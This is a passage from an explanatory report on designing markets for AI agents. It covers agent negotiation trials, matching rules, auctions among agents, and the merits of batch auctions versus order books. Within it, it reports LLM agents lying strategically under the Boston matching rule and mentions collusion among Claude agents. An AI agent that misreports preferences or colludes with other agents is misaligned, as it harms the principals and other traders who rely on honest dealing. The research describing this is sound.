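A broader estimate, based on all 782 sales in the four runs, is that Opus agents earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. A strong seller facing a weak buyer would therefore get about $5 more than a weak seller facing a strong buyer, on items with an average price of $20. Anthropic notes that the estimate could overstate the effect if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

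The price gap moved money between principals, so it isn't evidence of efficiency or inefficiency. The extra deals might have added surplus, but the number of deals is a poor measure of that. For example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned.

People didn't seem to notice the gap. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four runs without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation. The participants could also compare all four results,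 whereas someone who sells a ruby for $35 outside an experiment has no parallel run to show that it could have sold for $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining advantage was about a dollar and could have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

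Anthropic's footnotes compare the results to those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who studied how model size affects negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), they had models haggle with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer products. Different models got significantly different results for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Those models are older than Opus 4.5, so these errors may have become rarer. The imbalance between users is more likely to persist, because it depends on the difference between the two sides' models, which can remain even if both improve.

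Project Deal didn't test a central pricing rule, so there is only theory to suggest whether one would have closed the gap. For interchangeable goods, it should close much of the gap, because everyone in a batch auction trades at the same price, however well their agent argues. The ruby was a one-off, but an auction could still have helped. Suppose two buyers' agents bid their limits of $70 and $65, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The ruby sells for $65 whether Opus or Haiku represents the seller, as long as the seller's minimum is below $65. With only one interested buyer, though, the price would depend on that minimum, so an agent that set it too low would still cost the seller money.

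### Free negotiation against central matching

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with five central matching rules in the same markets. In each market, five applicants and five places had to pair up one to one, as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nursery schools. The markets have no prices, so the trial tests how an arbiter might match participants but not how it might set prices.

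Matching theorists call an outcome stable if no applicant and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer company X to company Y, and X would rather hire Ana. If Ben's agent reaches X first and X accepts him for good, Ana ends up at Y. The outcome is unstable because Ana and X both want to break their agreements and match with each other.

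Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, avoids this by making every acceptance provisional. Suppose Ana and Ben both apply to X, which holds Ana and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to Y. If Y is holding Cleo but prefers Ben, it holds Ben and drops Cleo, who applies to her next choice. Acceptances become final only when no unplaced applicant has anywhere left to apply.

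The Boston rule, named after the city's former school admissions system, makes each acceptance final immediately. Y fills its place with Cleo in the first round because she listed it first. When X rejects Ben, Y is already full, so he has to take his third choice. He would have done better by falsely listing Y as his first choice.

| Rule | How it matches | Truthful for applicants? | Result in the trial |
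|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Companies hold their best applicant so far and can still switch | Yes | Stable at least 86% of the time in every setting |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | As above, but it then removes claims that pushed someone else out and came to nothing | No, though lies that pay are hard to find | Efficient 60% to 100% of the time in most settings |
| Boston | Acceptances are final, with first choices first | No | Agents often lied, and often gained |
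| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order from what is left | Yes | Efficient at least 99% of the time in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade the priority they have at different companies | Yes | Mostly efficient 80% to 100% of the time, but below 50% in some settings |

Hoshino and colleagues tested two kinds of free negotiation, each lasting up to 30 rounds. In one, the system paired agents at random each round, and in the other, each applicant's agent chose whom to talk to. They ran every market 100 times in each of 30 settings, combining three scenarios, five sets of preferences and two models (GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

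Central matching did clearly better than negotiation on stability. With random pairing, negotiation produced stable outcomes at most 60% of the time in any setting, compared with at least 86% for deferred acceptance. Agents that chose their own partners did better, but most of their results were below 70%. In three settings they reached 99% or 100% and did as well as deferred acceptance. The preferences in those settings were probably easy to reconcile, since none of the three used the preference sets on which the rules' goals conflict.

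The efficiency results are even more one-sided, partly because of how Hoshino and colleagues measure efficiency. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient outcomes at least 99% of the time, while negotiation with random pairing never exceeded 46%. They count an outcome as efficient if no change could help one applicant without hurting another, regardless of companies' preferences. Random serial dictatorship also ignores those preferences, so it meets this standard almost automatically when applicants are honest, whereas in a negotiation a company can refuse. Each outcome counts as either efficient or not, so a score of 46% doesn't mean that applicants lost more than half of the possible gains.

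Stability is the fairer comparison because it counts both sides, but the central rules had an advantage on this measure too, because only the applicants' agents submitted rankings and the arbiter used the companies' real preferences. In an actual market, companies could misreport as well. The economist Alvin Roth proved that no rule can always produce stable matches and also make honest reporting the best choice for both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar limit for prices.

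Other features of the trial favoured negotiation. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, so it could in principle have worked out a stable match by itself. Agents in real negotiations would know far less. Negotiation also used more communication, with up to 300 messages per market compared with five lists for a central rule.

Stronger models would probably negotiate better than a small model or one with its reasoning turned off. Negotiation can work, since it reached 100% in some settings, and deferred acceptance has little room to improve. The gap between the two may well be smaller with current models, at least in markets of ten agents who know everything about each other.

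### How honest agents are

A central rule depends on accurate reports, and the agents reported honestly more often than people did. Hoshino and colleagues took some of their preferences and instructions from a laboratory experiment by Claudia Cerrone and colleagues, in which about 55% of people reported honestly under deferred acceptance, even though lying could not help them. The agents reported honestly 95% of the time. Under random serial dictatorship, 99% to 100% of agents were honest, compared with 40% to 60% of people in earlier experiments, though those experiments used different instructions.

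People were more honest under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, at about 70%, even though lying can help there. The agents became less honest, dropping to 87%, as theory would predict. Their lies often backfired, so they had noticed that lying might help but could not work out how. They did find useful lies under the Boston rule, where such lies are easier to find. A stronger model would presumably also find them under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.

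A midpoint batch auction gives the $7 buyer a reason to bid $6.20, and an agent that games the Boston rule might well do so. It would have less information than the agents in the trial, which knew everyone's preferences, because bidders in a sealed auction don't see each other's bids. The result is still a reason to use a truthful rule such as McAfee's in a small market with capable agents.

The agents' honesty may be partly due to their training data. Some named the matching rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. These rules have been in textbooks for decades, so agents might not be as honest in a marketplace with a new rule. Familiarity may not be enough either. Honesty is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, which is well known but harder to follow, and Gemini's honesty rate there was mostly between 70% and 90%. Wording also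 mattered. Under identical rules, 60% of outcomes were efficient when the parties were described as job seekers and companies, and 67% when they were described as students and schools.

Agents also seem to trade assets more as textbook theory predicts than people do. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in which people know an asset's real value but often push its price far above that value before it crashes. The language-model traders kept the price near the real value, with only small bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's.

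That is good news for pricing, but it comes from models available in early 2025 and an asset with a known value, which most assets don't have. The lack of variety is a concern, because mistakes cancel out only if traders make different ones. The result also means that simulations filled with agents are a poor guide to markets where people trade too.

### Preferences the agent never learned

Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent its principal's complete ranking. An agent working for a real person has to find out what that person prefers. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents can do this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then traded the books to find everyone something they would enjoy.

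Anthropic also compared each participant's own ranking of ten books with the agent's ranking for that person. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order, or about 27 of the 45 pairs for each participant, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and it may be, but it is a weak basis for trading.

Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book. If each agent has a 61% chance of realising this and their mistakes are independent, both agents will want the swap only 37% of the time. If both people would rather keep their own books, there is a 15% chance that both agents get it wrong and swap anyway. (The 61% is an average, so agents probably do better when a person feels strongly.)

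Sending the same two reports to a central arbiter doesn't change either number. The arbiter would still arrange the swap 37% of the time, and its decisions would always be correct when judged by the reports. A rule that gives agents a reason to report truthfully doesn't help, because it only stops them from hiding what they know.

According to Anthropic, the agents in Project Swap traded well once they were on the trading floor, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

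The two trials point to different problems that need different remedies. When agents know exactly what their principals want but negotiate a bad match, a central rule can repair most of the damage. It can't supply preferences that an agent never learned, so in a market like Project Swap, a longer interview would probably help more than a better matching rule. A stronger model might infer more from the same five-minute interview, but it can't reliably guess tastes that never came up.

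According to Aldridge, the main constraint on market design was once the rationality of traders, then speed, then control over the order of transactions, and is now how much participants can report about what they want. Project Swap suggests that problems can arise before anything is reported, if the agent knows too little.

An arbiter could help indirectly, because it can identify which comparisons affect the outcome. If a person is choosing among ten books, it might find that the outcome depends only on whether they prefer the thriller or the biography, and have the agent ask that instead of requesting a full ranking. The principal would still have to answer, and in Project Deal the agents could not ask their principals anything once trading began. As a result, one person ended up with a second snowboard.

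### An auction in place of a planner

Markets can also divide up work within a single task. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this with step-by-step auctions like those in Qi and colleagues' *Economy of Minds*. Each winner pays the agent before it, and the last agent collects the reward for a correct answer. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues usually compared the auctions with a single model that planned every step itself.

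The payments work backwards from the reward. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a correct answer and it costs an agent 5 cents to write one. Once another agent has gathered the evidence, the right to write the answer is worth up to 95 cents. If two writers compete, one might bid 90 cents, which goes to the agent that gathered the evidence, but a lone writer could bid one cent. The evidence gatherer would then lose money and leave, and the writer would have no evidence to work from.

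Gemp and colleagues saw this collapse in a simulated chain of translators. With one agent for each language pair, the market failed unless the platform paid large subsidies. With two competing agents per pair, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents per pair, all four methods did.

They also tested the auctions on real questions. In one task, eight publisher agents competed to supply documents to an agent that wrote the answer. In another, HotpotQA, the agents had to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among ten. Every agent in the auctions ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The costs below include that of a central assessor, a language model that scored how relevant each agent was at each step.

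| Method | News questions: correct | Cost per question | HotpotQA: correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Auction among Flash-Lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On the news questions, the auction came within about five percentage points of the much stronger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than the cheap model alone and cost eight times as much. The cheap model was already good at that task, so the auction had little to improve, although each bidder had seen only one of the ten paragraphs.

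On HotpotQA, the auction's central assessor cost 0.325 cents per question, and the bidding agents' own work cost the remaining 0.019 cents. On the news questions, the assessor accounted for almost half of the cost. The market is therefore only partly decentralised, since one program runs the auctions and another gives the bidders an estimate of how useful each of them is likely to be.

In a third test, on olympiad-level maths problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash agents bid to write, check and improve solutions. They got 74.8% right, while a central controller that decided when to ask for more work got 72.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. The controller used slightly fewer rounds of improvement, 0.24 per problem against the auction's 0.28. This test is probably the closest comparison with a planner, because both methods could divide the work.

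None of the tests included an auction among agents as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better single model would need less help from specialists, so the gain on the news questions may not carry over to stronger agents. Gemp and colleagues also assume that bidders don't collude, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among Claude agents.

Gemp and colleagues considered language models too unreliable at judging their own costs and chances of success to set the bids in these auctions, so they trained a small neural network to bid for each agent. Benchmarks such as Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, test how models trade with only a prompt to guide them. The auction answered 73.4% of the news questions correctly with one training method but only 40.0% with another, which was worse than the cheap model working alone.

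The networks could learn what a step was worth because the agents did many similar tasks and a reward followed each correct answer. A company that buys thousands of similar research jobs could train its bidders in the same way. In Project Swap, each employee wanted one summer read, and the employee's agent would have learned whether it had chosen well only after trading ended.

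## Choosing when orders are matched: continuously or in batches

In the earlier examples of batch auctions, every offer had been submitted before matching began. In a real market, offers and news keep arriving, so the designer has to decide how long to wait before matching. An order book matches compatible offers immediately, which suits a buyer in a hurry but also lets whoever reacts first to news profit from other traders' open offers.

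### Why an order book pays for speed

Suppose an hour on a standard chip is worth $6.50. A market maker, a trader that keeps both a buy and a sell offer open, will buy an hour at $6.49 and sell one at $6.51. It earns the gap between the two prices, the spread. Then a large data centre loses power, and everyone can see that an hour is now worth $6.60. The market maker's sell offer is out of date, and a race begins:

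1. The market maker sends a message withdrawing its $6.51 offer.
2. Other fast traders send messages accepting the offer, which would get them an hour for 9 cents less than it is worth.
3. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in the order in which they arrive.
4. If the withdrawal comes first, nobody gains. Otherwise the market maker loses 9 cents to the fastest of the other traders.

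Traders call this sniping. It rewards low latency, meaning a short delay between an event and a trader's order reaching the market. If a market maker races four equally fast firms, it wins one time in five and loses 9 cents the other four times.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the order book's rules cause races to trade first on news. An order book runs in continuous time and processes messages one at a time, so there are no ties. Even if five firms with identical equipment see the news at the same instant, one of them has to come first. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, add that races are natural in any system of independent programs that act asynchronously. An order book full of AI agents would therefore have races even if nobody planned them.

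The market maker covers its losses by charging a wider spread to ordinary traders, who trade because they need computing time and not because of the news. Let *a* be the number of ordinary trades per hour, *b* the number of times per hour that news moves the value, *J* the size of a move and *s* the spread. In Budish and colleagues' model, competition pushes the spread to the level at which

*a* × *s*/2 = *b* × Pr(*J* > *s*/2) × E[*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2]

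The left side is the market maker's hourly income from ordinary trades, each of which earns it half the spread. The right side is the hourly value of sniping, which is the number of moves per hour times the chance that a move is larger than half the spread (otherwise the offer isn't worth sniping) times the average gain when it is. A slow market maker, which loses every race, breaks even at this spread.

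Suppose there are 90 ordinary trades an hour, and news moves the value by 10 cents ten times an hour. Half the spread is then 1 cent, because 90 × 1 = 10 × (10 − 1). The fast market maker collects 90 cents an hour from ordinary traders and loses 9 cents in eight of the ten races, which leaves it with 18 cents. Each of the four other firms wins two races an hour and also makes 18 cents, so no firm would gain by switching roles. If a fast connection costs 18 cents an hour, all five firms break even, and the 90 cents that ordinary traders pay in spreads all goes on connections.

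If all five firms doubled their speed, each would still win one race in five, so the group would be no better off. But a firm that didn't keep up would lose every time. Budish and colleagues found that competition among real trading firms had raised the speed needed to catch the opportunities without making them smaller or rarer. They estimated that one type of race, to profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

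### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data include trades and open offers but not messages that arrived too late, so researchers could see the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used a formal legal request to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest companies listed there, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

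An average company among the largest hundred had 537 races a day in its shares, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The exchange's computers add some randomness at that scale, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and 44% under the broadest definition, which allows up to 3 thousandths of a second between messages.

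The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But with 537 races a day in each of a hundred shares, the total comes to more than £100,000 a day. Six firms won 82% of the races. They accounted for about 80% of the trading against open offers in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that were accepted, so much of the money went from other firms to these six.

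Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost traders 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the trading that takes place outside races, or about 53p on a trade of £10,000. Traders were paying a little over 3 basis points in spreads, so they estimate ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. Extending their estimates to stock markets worldwide gives a total cost of about $5 billion a year.

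These figures show that sniping is a regular part of trading, although 53p will matter little to someone who trades twice a year. The 17% is a prediction, which assumes that market makers would pass on to customers everything they stopped losing to snipers. Budish also has a stake in the result because he co-wrote the original proposal for batch auctions.

### How a batch auction works

Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction at short, fixed intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Each auction has five steps:

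1. The arbiter collects offers during the interval and keeps them sealed. Traders can change or withdraw an offer until the interval ends.
2. It adds any offers left over from earlier auctions and sorts them all by price.
3. If any bids and asks overlap, it clears them at one price, as in the earlier eight-trader example.
4. If there is too much supply or demand at exactly that price, it rations.
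5. It announces the price and the quantity traded, and carries unfilled offers over to the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

Suppose sellers offer 80 hours of computing time at $6.30 or less. One agent bids $7 for 50 hours, and two others bid $6.50 for 40 and 20 hours. The price is $6.50, and the $7 bidder gets all 50 hours. The other two want 60 hours but only 30 are left, so each gets half of what it asked for, 20 and 10 hours, regardless of which bid earlier in the interval. The unfilled parts of their bids carry over to the next auction, where they rank ahead of new bids at $6.50.

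This way of rationing gives agents a reason to ask for more than they want. If the agent that wants 40 hours asks for 80, it gets 24 hours instead of 20, though it risks having to buy all 80 if supply is plentiful.

A batch auction protects the market maker by usually giving it time to react to news. If the data centre fails halfway through the interval, the market maker can withdraw its $6.51 offer well before the auction, and it loses nothing by being a few millionths of a second late. Fast traders can exploit only news that arrives so close to the auction that slower traders can't act on it in time.

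### Choosing an interval for agents that think for seconds

The right interval between auctions depends on how far ahead the fast traders are. On the London exchange, their lead was around 10 millionths of a second, so with an auction every tenth of a second, it would matter for only about one news event in 10,000. The gap between language-model agents could be much larger. A short program that follows a price feed can react in milliseconds, while an agent that reads the news, checks its principal's instructions and writes a new offer may need several seconds.

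Suppose fast agents need one second to react, slow agents need four, and the arbiter clears the market every 60 seconds. If news arrives at second 30, the slow agents respond by second 34, well before the market clears. If it arrives at second 58, the fast agents respond at second 59, but the slow agents would respond at second 62, which is too late. After second 59, nobody can respond in time. Fast agents can therefore exploit their lead only on news that arrives between seconds 56 and 59, which is 5% of the time. In an order book, the same three-second lead gives them an advantage whenever news arrives.

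| Time between auctions | Share of time when a 3-second lead helps | Average wait for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% | 0.05 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 2.5 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 20% | 7.5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 2.5 minutes |

An interval designed for stock exchanges would do nothing for these slow agents, because 30 auctions would take place while they were still thinking.

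Even in the exposed 5%, sniping is less profitable than in an order book. Suppose the value of an hour rises to $6.60 at second 57, and a slow market maker can't withdraw its $6.51 offer. If two fast agents want the hour, either would gain by outbidding the other at any price below $6.60, so the price rises to about $6.60 and the market maker loses almost nothing. Budish and colleagues describe this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price. This requires at least two competing fast agents, because a lone one could bid $6.51 and keep the 9 cents.

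A longer interval also brings more traders into each auction. If two buyers and two sellers arrive every 15 seconds, an auction every 15 seconds has two traders on each side, and an auction every 60 seconds has eight. By Satterthwaite and Williams's calculations, this increase cuts the share of surplus lost to dishonest bidding from 7.4% to 0.4%.

Some evidence suggests that the time between auctions also affects stability. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2022) took a sequence of orders from an order book and matched them in batches. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices as the order book, while auctions one minute apart made price crashes significantly less severe. However, traders would probably send different orders under different rules, which this method can't capture. By contrast, *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time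 auction* (2025) uses a theoretical model in which traders do adapt, and finds that batches make trading easier but worsen volatility.

### What waiting costs

Having to wait for the next auction is a disadvantage. Flanagan (2014), in *Batch Auctions Could Combat HFT*, reported the trading industry's objection that batches take away certainty and immediacy. A market maker that sells 100 hours of computing time may want to buy 100 hours elsewhere straight away, in case the price rises. With an order book, it knows at once that the sale has gone through, but in a batch auction it finds out only when the interval ends, so it may charge a wider spread to cover the risk.

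*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) ranks three market designs using a model in which each trader has a value for the item and a cost per unit of time spent waiting. The designs are a visible order book, a batch auction and a dark pool, which is an order book that hides its offers until they trade. Dark pools rank first, visible order books second and batch auctions last.

Batching reduces surplus through delay and rationing. Traders arrive throughout the interval, so on average they wait for half of it, however urgent their need. In the eight-trader market from the pricing examples, if waiting costs each principal 1 cent a second, a 60-second interval wastes 8 × 30 × $0.01 = $2.40 of the $14 surplus. That is a little less than the $3 lost when the order book's offers arrived in an unlucky order. Rationing reduces surplus because traders who expect to miss out may not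 take part. In Aldridge's simulation, 39.9% of potential traders joined the batch auction, compared with 43.6% for the visible order book and 46.1% for the dark pool. Total welfare was 52% higher in the visible order book than in the batch auction.

Aldridge's survey discloses in a footnote that Aldridge's firm, AbleBlox, is developing a dark pool for blockchains, the design that ranks first. This doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but the result depends on which costs the model includes. The model counts the costs of waiting and trading but not of speed, so it omits the main saving that Budish and colleagues claim for batches. In the simulation, only about five traders arrived per interval, so the auctions were thin. The ranking also has limits that matter for new agent markets. Batches no longer rank last when traders arrive at less than about half that rate, and the dark pool has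 an advantage only if a busy visible market nearby supplies reference prices.

### How often news arrives

Du and Zhu (2016), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, study how often a market should hold auctions. More frequent auctions let traders respond to news sooner. But a trader that expects another auction soon also asks for less in the current one, to avoid moving the price against itself. An agent that needs 1,000 hours might bid for most of them in an hourly auction, but split the order into hundreds of small bids if there were an auction every second. The hours would then take longer to reach the agents that value them most. Du and Zhu prove that, until new information arrives, the loss from this delay outweighs the benefit of the extra auctions.

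The best auction frequency therefore depends on how news arrives. If it arrives on a schedule and traders start with identical positions, there should be one auction per announcement. For example, if a cluster operator publishes its spare capacity every hour, an auction should follow each announcement, and extra auctions in between would do harm.

If news is unpredictable, the best number of auctions per hour is always higher than

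(*n*α/2 − 1/3) × μ

where *n* is the number of traders, μ is the average number of news events per hour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as traders worry more about others knowing something they don't. With 20 traders, α at 0.9 and one news event an hour, the formula gives 8.7 auctions an hour, or one about every seven minutes. With 200 traders, it gives one every 40 seconds. Du and Zhu found that the true optimum is very close to this minimum.

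Du and Zhu also estimated the best auction frequency for real assets. For four heavily traded futures contracts and the upper half of a sample of 146 US stocks, it ranged from a few to a few thousand auctions per second. For small companies' shares, which have fewer investors and less news, it was one auction every few seconds or minutes. They warn that only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

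Aldridge's survey cites these results as part of the case against batches, on the grounds that unpredictable news calls for frequent trading. That is fair for a market as busy as S&P 500 futures, where even a one-second interval may be too long, but the same results favour slower trading in thin markets. Du and Zhu suggest that assets that trade through private deals might do better to start with periodic auctions than with continuous trading. A new market in which 20 agents buy a specialised service probably resembles these assets more than S&P 500 futures. The model also measures only how well the assets end up distributed, and leaves out the money that firms spend on speed, which would be a further reason to slow down.

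### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

Taiwan provides the most direct evidence, because its stock exchange used batches for ordinary trading and then gave them up. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened the interval between batches in four steps from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall, although Aldridge notes that its measures of how well prices reflected information gave mixed results.

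On 23 March 2020 the exchange replaced the five-second auctions with an order book. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected more efficient trading and wanted traders to see information before a trade as well as after it. The effect of the change is very hard to measure because it came during the pandemic sell-off, which had wiped $340 billion off the market in two weeks. Some traders worried that problems with the new system would add to the turmoil.

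Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang studied the switch in a 2026 paper that Aldridge summarises. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices reflected information better. These shares also earned unusually high returns, which benefited their owners. Prices of large companies' shares became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the benefits, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

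Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) gives a more positive account, reporting narrower spreads, higher volume and steadier prices after the switch to continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a market maker whose business depends on continuous trading. Other figures show that effective spreads jumped on the day of the switch and stayed at the higher level, as the theory of sniping predicts. Effective spreads measure how far the price of a trade is from the middle of the best buy and sell offers.

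The pandemic may explain some of this disagreement. Spreads widen when prices are volatile and narrow when markets calm down, so the result can depend on which weeks a study compares. The finding that faster traders did better than individual investors is easier to reconcile with the theory, since continuous trading could have improved prices on average while moving money from slow traders to fast ones.

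The Taiwan evidence also conflicts with Du and Zhu's estimates, which suggest that small companies' shares should trade every few seconds or minutes. In Lee, Riccò and Wang's study, those shares gained most when five-second auctions ended. The two studies measure different things, and a price can react faster to news without the shares reaching the people who value them most. Still, theoretical arguments for batches in thin agent markets need to account for the Taiwan result. A cautious designer might test both systems on comparable goods before choosing one.

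### Borrowed prices in Europe

Europe has batch auctions too, but they run alongside continuous trading. They grew after new European Union rules capped trading in dark pools, and their growth prompted the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, to examine them. Its 2019 report, which Aldridge summarises, found that traders had tied 99.9% of the orders in these auctions to a reference price from elsewhere. About 80% of the orders traded at the midpoint of the spread in the continuous market.

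An order of this kind might be to buy 100 shares at the midpoint between the main exchange's best buying and selling prices. If those are $6.49 and $6.51, the auction trades at $6.50, whatever the bidders privately think the shares are worth. ESMA proposed that auctions that trade only at the midpoint should no longer count as forming prices. Aldridge concludes more broadly that batch venues that take their prices from elsewhere do nothing to discover them.

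That is a strong criticism of these auctions but a weaker one of batch auctions in general, because the traders could copy a price from an order book running alongside. When a good trades only in a batch auction, such as time on a private cluster, bidders have no price to copy and have to name their own. The risk arises when an agent marketplace offers a batch auction and an order book for the same good. Agents could learn to tie every bid to the order book's price, and if most trading then moved to the auction, that price would come from fewer and fewer trades.

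In April 2026 ESMA opened a review of European stock trading that covers frequent batch auctions and closing auctions. It reported a shift from 2022 to 2025 away from visible continuous trading and towards alternatives, including batch auctions. European traders seem willing to use batch auctions when they have a choice, even if the auctions take their prices from elsewhere.

### A simulation that was hard to repeat

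Computer simulations have also influenced this debate. In one that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman published in 2016, simple programs trade one asset on two exchanges. Ordinary traders see the other exchange's prices after a delay, but one fast trader sees both exchanges' prices immediately. If the asset is on sale for $6.40 on one exchange while someone bids $6.55 on the other, the fast trader buys on the first and sells on the second, keeping 15 cents. Wah and Wellman found that this arbitrage reduced ordinary traders' gains and made trading harder. Several studies and policy briefs on alternative market designs have cited the model.

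In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (April 2026) tried to rebuild Wah and Wellman's model. The original paper left out details they needed, so they also consulted code that Wah and Wellman had released with a later study. With both, they reproduced the direction of most results, but their numbers did not match the published ones whenever the model included a delay, which is the part that matters for sniping. The released code did not reproduce the published numbers either.

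Much of the difficulty came from the greedy strategy, a rule that lets an ordinary trader accept an existing offer immediately if it already provides most of the profit the trader was aiming for. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues interpreted this rule differently, splitting trade between two exchanges made trades happen faster in every experiment and left traders better off in most of them. These results are more favourable to splitting trade than those in the original paper.

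The replication weakens a simulation that people had used to argue for new market designs. It did not test batch auctions, and it doesn't affect the London measurements, which come from real messages. The programs in that simulation were far simpler than language-model agents, yet a small change in when they accepted offers altered the conclusions. Anyone who simulates an agent market to choose between an order book and batches should therefore vary how eagerly the agents accept offers, and publish the code.

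## Treating slow participants fairly

A batch auction removes most of the profit from being slightly ahead of everyone else. But some participants are a long way behind, such as an agent that thinks for a minute or a person who looks at offers once a day. Whether a market treats them fairly depends on which of these conditions it has to meet:

- Equal access: everyone can see the same offers and accept them on the same terms.
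- No loss from delay: a slow participant does as well as it would have done at the others' speed.
- No worse than staying out: a slow participant doesn't lose by taking part.

Suppose one seller offers an hour of computing time at $6 and another offers one at $8. Two agents see both offers at the same moment, and each wants one hour, which its principal values at $10. The first agent replies in a second and takes the $6 hour. The second needs four seconds and gets the $8 hour, so its principal gains $2, which is still better than not trading. If the agents had been equally fast, each would have got the cheaper hour half the time, and the second agent's principal would have gained $3 on average. The delay therefore cost that principal $1 on average, even though the market gave both agents equal access.

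A market can become fairer without making slow participants better off. For example, a batch auction at the lowest clearing price would charge both agents $8. This removes the loss from delay, but the slow agent's principal still gains only $2, because the extra money the fast agent pays goes to the cheaper seller.

Slow participants who leave offers open can do worse than if they had stayed out. In the sniping example, a slow market maker lost 9 cents on each hour it sold when news arrived, and it needed nine ordinary trades at a cent each to earn that back.

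### A race without an order book

The $6 hour goes to the faster agent because an order book serves whoever comes first. Agents can also create such a race by how they choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives order proposals and pays for the one it wants.

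The team invented customers and businesses in two trades, Mexican restaurants and contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, a customer who wanted outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average would gain $12 from a restaurant that offered both and charged $10, but lose $10 if a restaurant charging the same price had no outdoor seating.

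The agents ran on commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and three smaller open models. With ideal search, each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the largest possible total gain for customers. With realistic search, assistants wrote their own queries and paged through results ten at a time. The commercial models still did better than picking at random among businesses with the right items, or picking the cheapest of them, but worse than picking at random among businesses that met every requirement.

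Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

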